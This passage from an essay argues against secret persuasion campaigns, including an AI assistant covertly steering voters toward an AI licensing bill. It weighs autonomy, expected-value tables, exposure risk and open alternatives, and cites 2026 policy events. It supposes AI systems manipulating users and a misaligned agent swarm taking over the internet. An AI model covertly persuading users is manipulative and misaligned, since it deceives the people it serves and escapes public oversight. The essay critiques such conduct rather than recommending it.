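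One participant in the debate about gain-of-function research asked what we would think of someone who released a harmless virus that made people more willing to ban such research. Another replied that a fairer comparison was a harmless virus that made everyone immune to other viruses, and thought releasing it would obviously be right. It would be presumptuous to release either virus without asking people. But people who had caught the immunity virus could still judge for themselves whether releasing it was wrong, while the first virus would alter the judgment they needed to decide that. Hidden persuasion about a law also alters the judgment voters would need to evaluate the persuasion, so their later approval couldn't vindicate it.

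A treatment may also have unwanted effects. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that increasing empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher toward outsiders. Similarly, a campaign that convinces voters of AI's enormous power might lead them to demand that their own country build it first.

### Higher stakes and open laws

Several writers in the nudge debate would turn to laws when nudges aren't enough. The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), recommends banning cigarettes and requiring people to save more. She would grab the arm of someone who was about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and wouldn't listen to a warning. She thinks many ordinary bad decisions are essentially like his. In her view, whether to interfere depends only on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including the psychological ones.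 She thinks nudging gives us "the worst of both worlds" because it manipulates people and still leaves them free to smoke.

Conly wants an elected government to pass laws that everyone can see, though defenders of hidden persuasion might cite her views that education often fails and that autonomy is "not all that valuable". She also says that errors of reasoning are common to all of us, so they don't entitle any group to rule over the rest. The people behind a hidden campaign are prone to the same errors as the voters they steer. Hidden persuasion also differs from grabbing the arm of the man with the antifreeze, who knows that somebody stopped him and can read the label afterwards.

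Conly's laws are controversial because they protect people from themselves. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. A review of *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts a reckless driver with a motorcyclist who doesn't wear a helmet. We can tell the driver that he endangered his fellow citizens, but it "seems a stretch" to punish the motorcyclist for failing to respect herself. A developer who trains a dangerous model is like the driver because the model could kill strangers, and preventing that is a purpose even Mill would accept.

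A developer could object that most unlicensed training runs would harm nobody. The review cites John Gardner and Stephen Shute, who read the harm principle as allowing the state to criminalise a harmless act if leaving it legal would cause harm. If developers could each decide for themselves whether they needed a licence, the most careless would probably decide that they didn't.

Sunstein also supports much more than nudges. From 2009 to 2012, he headed the White House office that reviews regulations, and the government issued more than 2,000 of them in that time. The vast majority didn't involve nudging, and some were strict rules on food safety, workplace safety and the climate. He sees no conflict in supporting both fuel economy labels and fuel economy standards.

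Higher stakes are a good reason for stricter rules about dangerous conduct, but a hidden campaign puts pressure on the voters who are deciding whether those rules are needed. Voters can't contest an influence they haven't noticed, whereas a developer who thinks a licensing law is a mistake can read it, challenge it in court and campaign to repeal it.

### What if the law can't pass in time?

Supporters can reply that the law will not pass without hidden influence, and that waiting is too dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known case that time is short. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet,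 perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

If the law can't pass because voters haven't heard of the danger, the group can tell them openly. If voters have heard of it and still disagree, a hidden campaign would overrule a decision that is theirs to make. The reply is strongest when voters aren't paying attention, since Version 3 reaches people who would never open a campaign chatbot. But legislatures pass many laws that most voters have no opinion about, and the group can openly make its case to a few hundred legislators.

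Hidden persuasion is also a poor remedy for slow institutions. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of it had little effect. Even if it worked better for the licensing bill, that bill would still have to get through committees, votes and perhaps the courts. Secretly changing voters' minds wouldn't make any of these steps much faster unless the legislature was waiting for public pressure.

Open methods can be quick when officials want them to be. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Neither step replaces a law, and VandeHei and Allen see no real enforcement so far, but a government that took the danger seriously could use temporary rules while it debated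 permanent ones.

### When consequences outweigh autonomy

These replies don't refute someone who treats autonomy as one value among others. Suppose the director of the advocacy group thinks that secretly steering 10,000 voters is as bad as one death. Steering 100 million voters would then be as bad as 10,000 deaths. There are about eight billion people, so if the campaign lowered the chance of extinction by one in 800,000, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation and make up for the steering, even without counting future generations.

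A critic may say that autonomy shouldn't be traded in this way. The review of *Against Autonomy* distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Someone who promotes liberty will restrict it in one case to get more of it overall, while someone who honours it respects each person's liberty even when restricting it would produce more. The distinction explains why deceiving a voter wrongs her even if more people end up free. But nobody will have any autonomy to honour if everyone dies, and few people would refuse to deceive a voter if this were certain to save humanity.

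The director isn't certain, however, and the high stakes also magnify her mistakes. Suppose that the bill would either lower or raise the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. It might raise the chance if Ben is right about unaccountable companies. The average result of getting it passed depends on how likely it is to help:

| Chance that the bill helps | Average effect on lives |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.6 million saved |
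| 50 percent | None |
| 45 percent | 800,000 lost |

The director may sincerely believe that the chance is 60 percent. If a fair reading of the evidence puts it at 45 percent, her secret campaign would do enormous harm. She would have trouble noticing the error because she is campaigning for the bill, and nobody outside the group can point it out because the campaign is secret.

She also has to consider the risk that people discover the campaign. Suppose it raises the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point if it stays secret and lowers that chance by ten points if it's exposed. Then the campaign hurts the bill overall if the risk of exposure is above one in eleven. Many employees would have to keep quiet about Version 3, and any user could notice the pattern.

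The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom the review quotes, thought compulsion was bad if it had a bad aim, if it wasn't likely to achieve a good one, or if it cost too much. Applied to hidden persuasion, his test would require the director to have good grounds for believing that:

- the danger is real and the bill would reduce it on balance
- hidden persuasion would improve the bill's chances by more than the best open campaign could
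- the gain would exceed the harm from deceiving voters, from possible exposure and from other groups copying the method

The comparison with an open campaign is the easiest to overlook. If an open campaign would achieve almost as much, secrecy adds very little, however large the danger. This is a serious possibility, because there is evidence that secrecy can weaken persuasion.

Other groups will make similar calculations. If ten groups consider secret campaigns and nine decide they are too risky, the most confident group may still go ahead, and it is likely to be the one that made the biggest mistake. One of the ten might be the trade association, which can also argue that survival is at stake. Even Amodei, who wants strict rules, says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

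A superhuman AI might satisfy the first condition better than any human director. But voters have no easy way to know whether it is aligned, and a misaligned system would say the same things about its rivals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's own warning that AI companies pose a risk, partly because some have "the possibility of influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users". If the persuasion is hidden, the public has to trust both the system and its owner without being able to check either.

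The lie to the murderer is easier to justify than months of secret influence over an electorate because the danger is immediate, the liar knows what will happen otherwise and only one person is deceived. A comparable case in AI would be a technician who lies to a reckless colleague to keep him from starting a lethal model tonight. Someone can accept that lie without accepting secret influence over an electorate.

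### Does open persuasion have to fail first?

The fourth premise of the argument from stakes is that no open method would do as much, so the director should at least have tried one seriously. It would be unreasonable to demand certainty that gentler methods have failed, because by the time we have it, it may be too late, a worry someone raised in the discussion of pivotal acts. But she needs evidence that open persuasion is failing and that a hidden campaign would succeed where it fails.

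There was plenty of open persuasion to learn from in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide. One of his reasons for slowing down was to give the public more time to deliberate. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation but called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

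These efforts haven't yet produced the intended laws. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, and Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Washington is losing patience with AI leaders. But eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, and Congress has a bill before it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. It would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

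Open campaigns also attract objections that hidden ones avoid. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argues that only large companies can absorb the cost of Amodei's rules. VandeHei and Allen mention safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them. Legislators can use this exchange to decide which developers the rules should cover.

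Even people who agree about the danger want different laws. Amodei proposes risk assessments, audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The FRONTIER Act relies on audits and reporting. None of these proposals exactly matches the licensing bill. The threat of extinction may mean that something must be done, but people running a hidden campaign would also be choosing for voters which of these laws to adopt.

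Suspicion is already high without a hidden campaign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, set off a new push for AI rules when he resigned in September, and Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If someone then exposed an assistant that had secretly argued for the licensing bill, many people would conclude that Sacks had been right about the whole movement, and would have less reason to believe the next honest warning.
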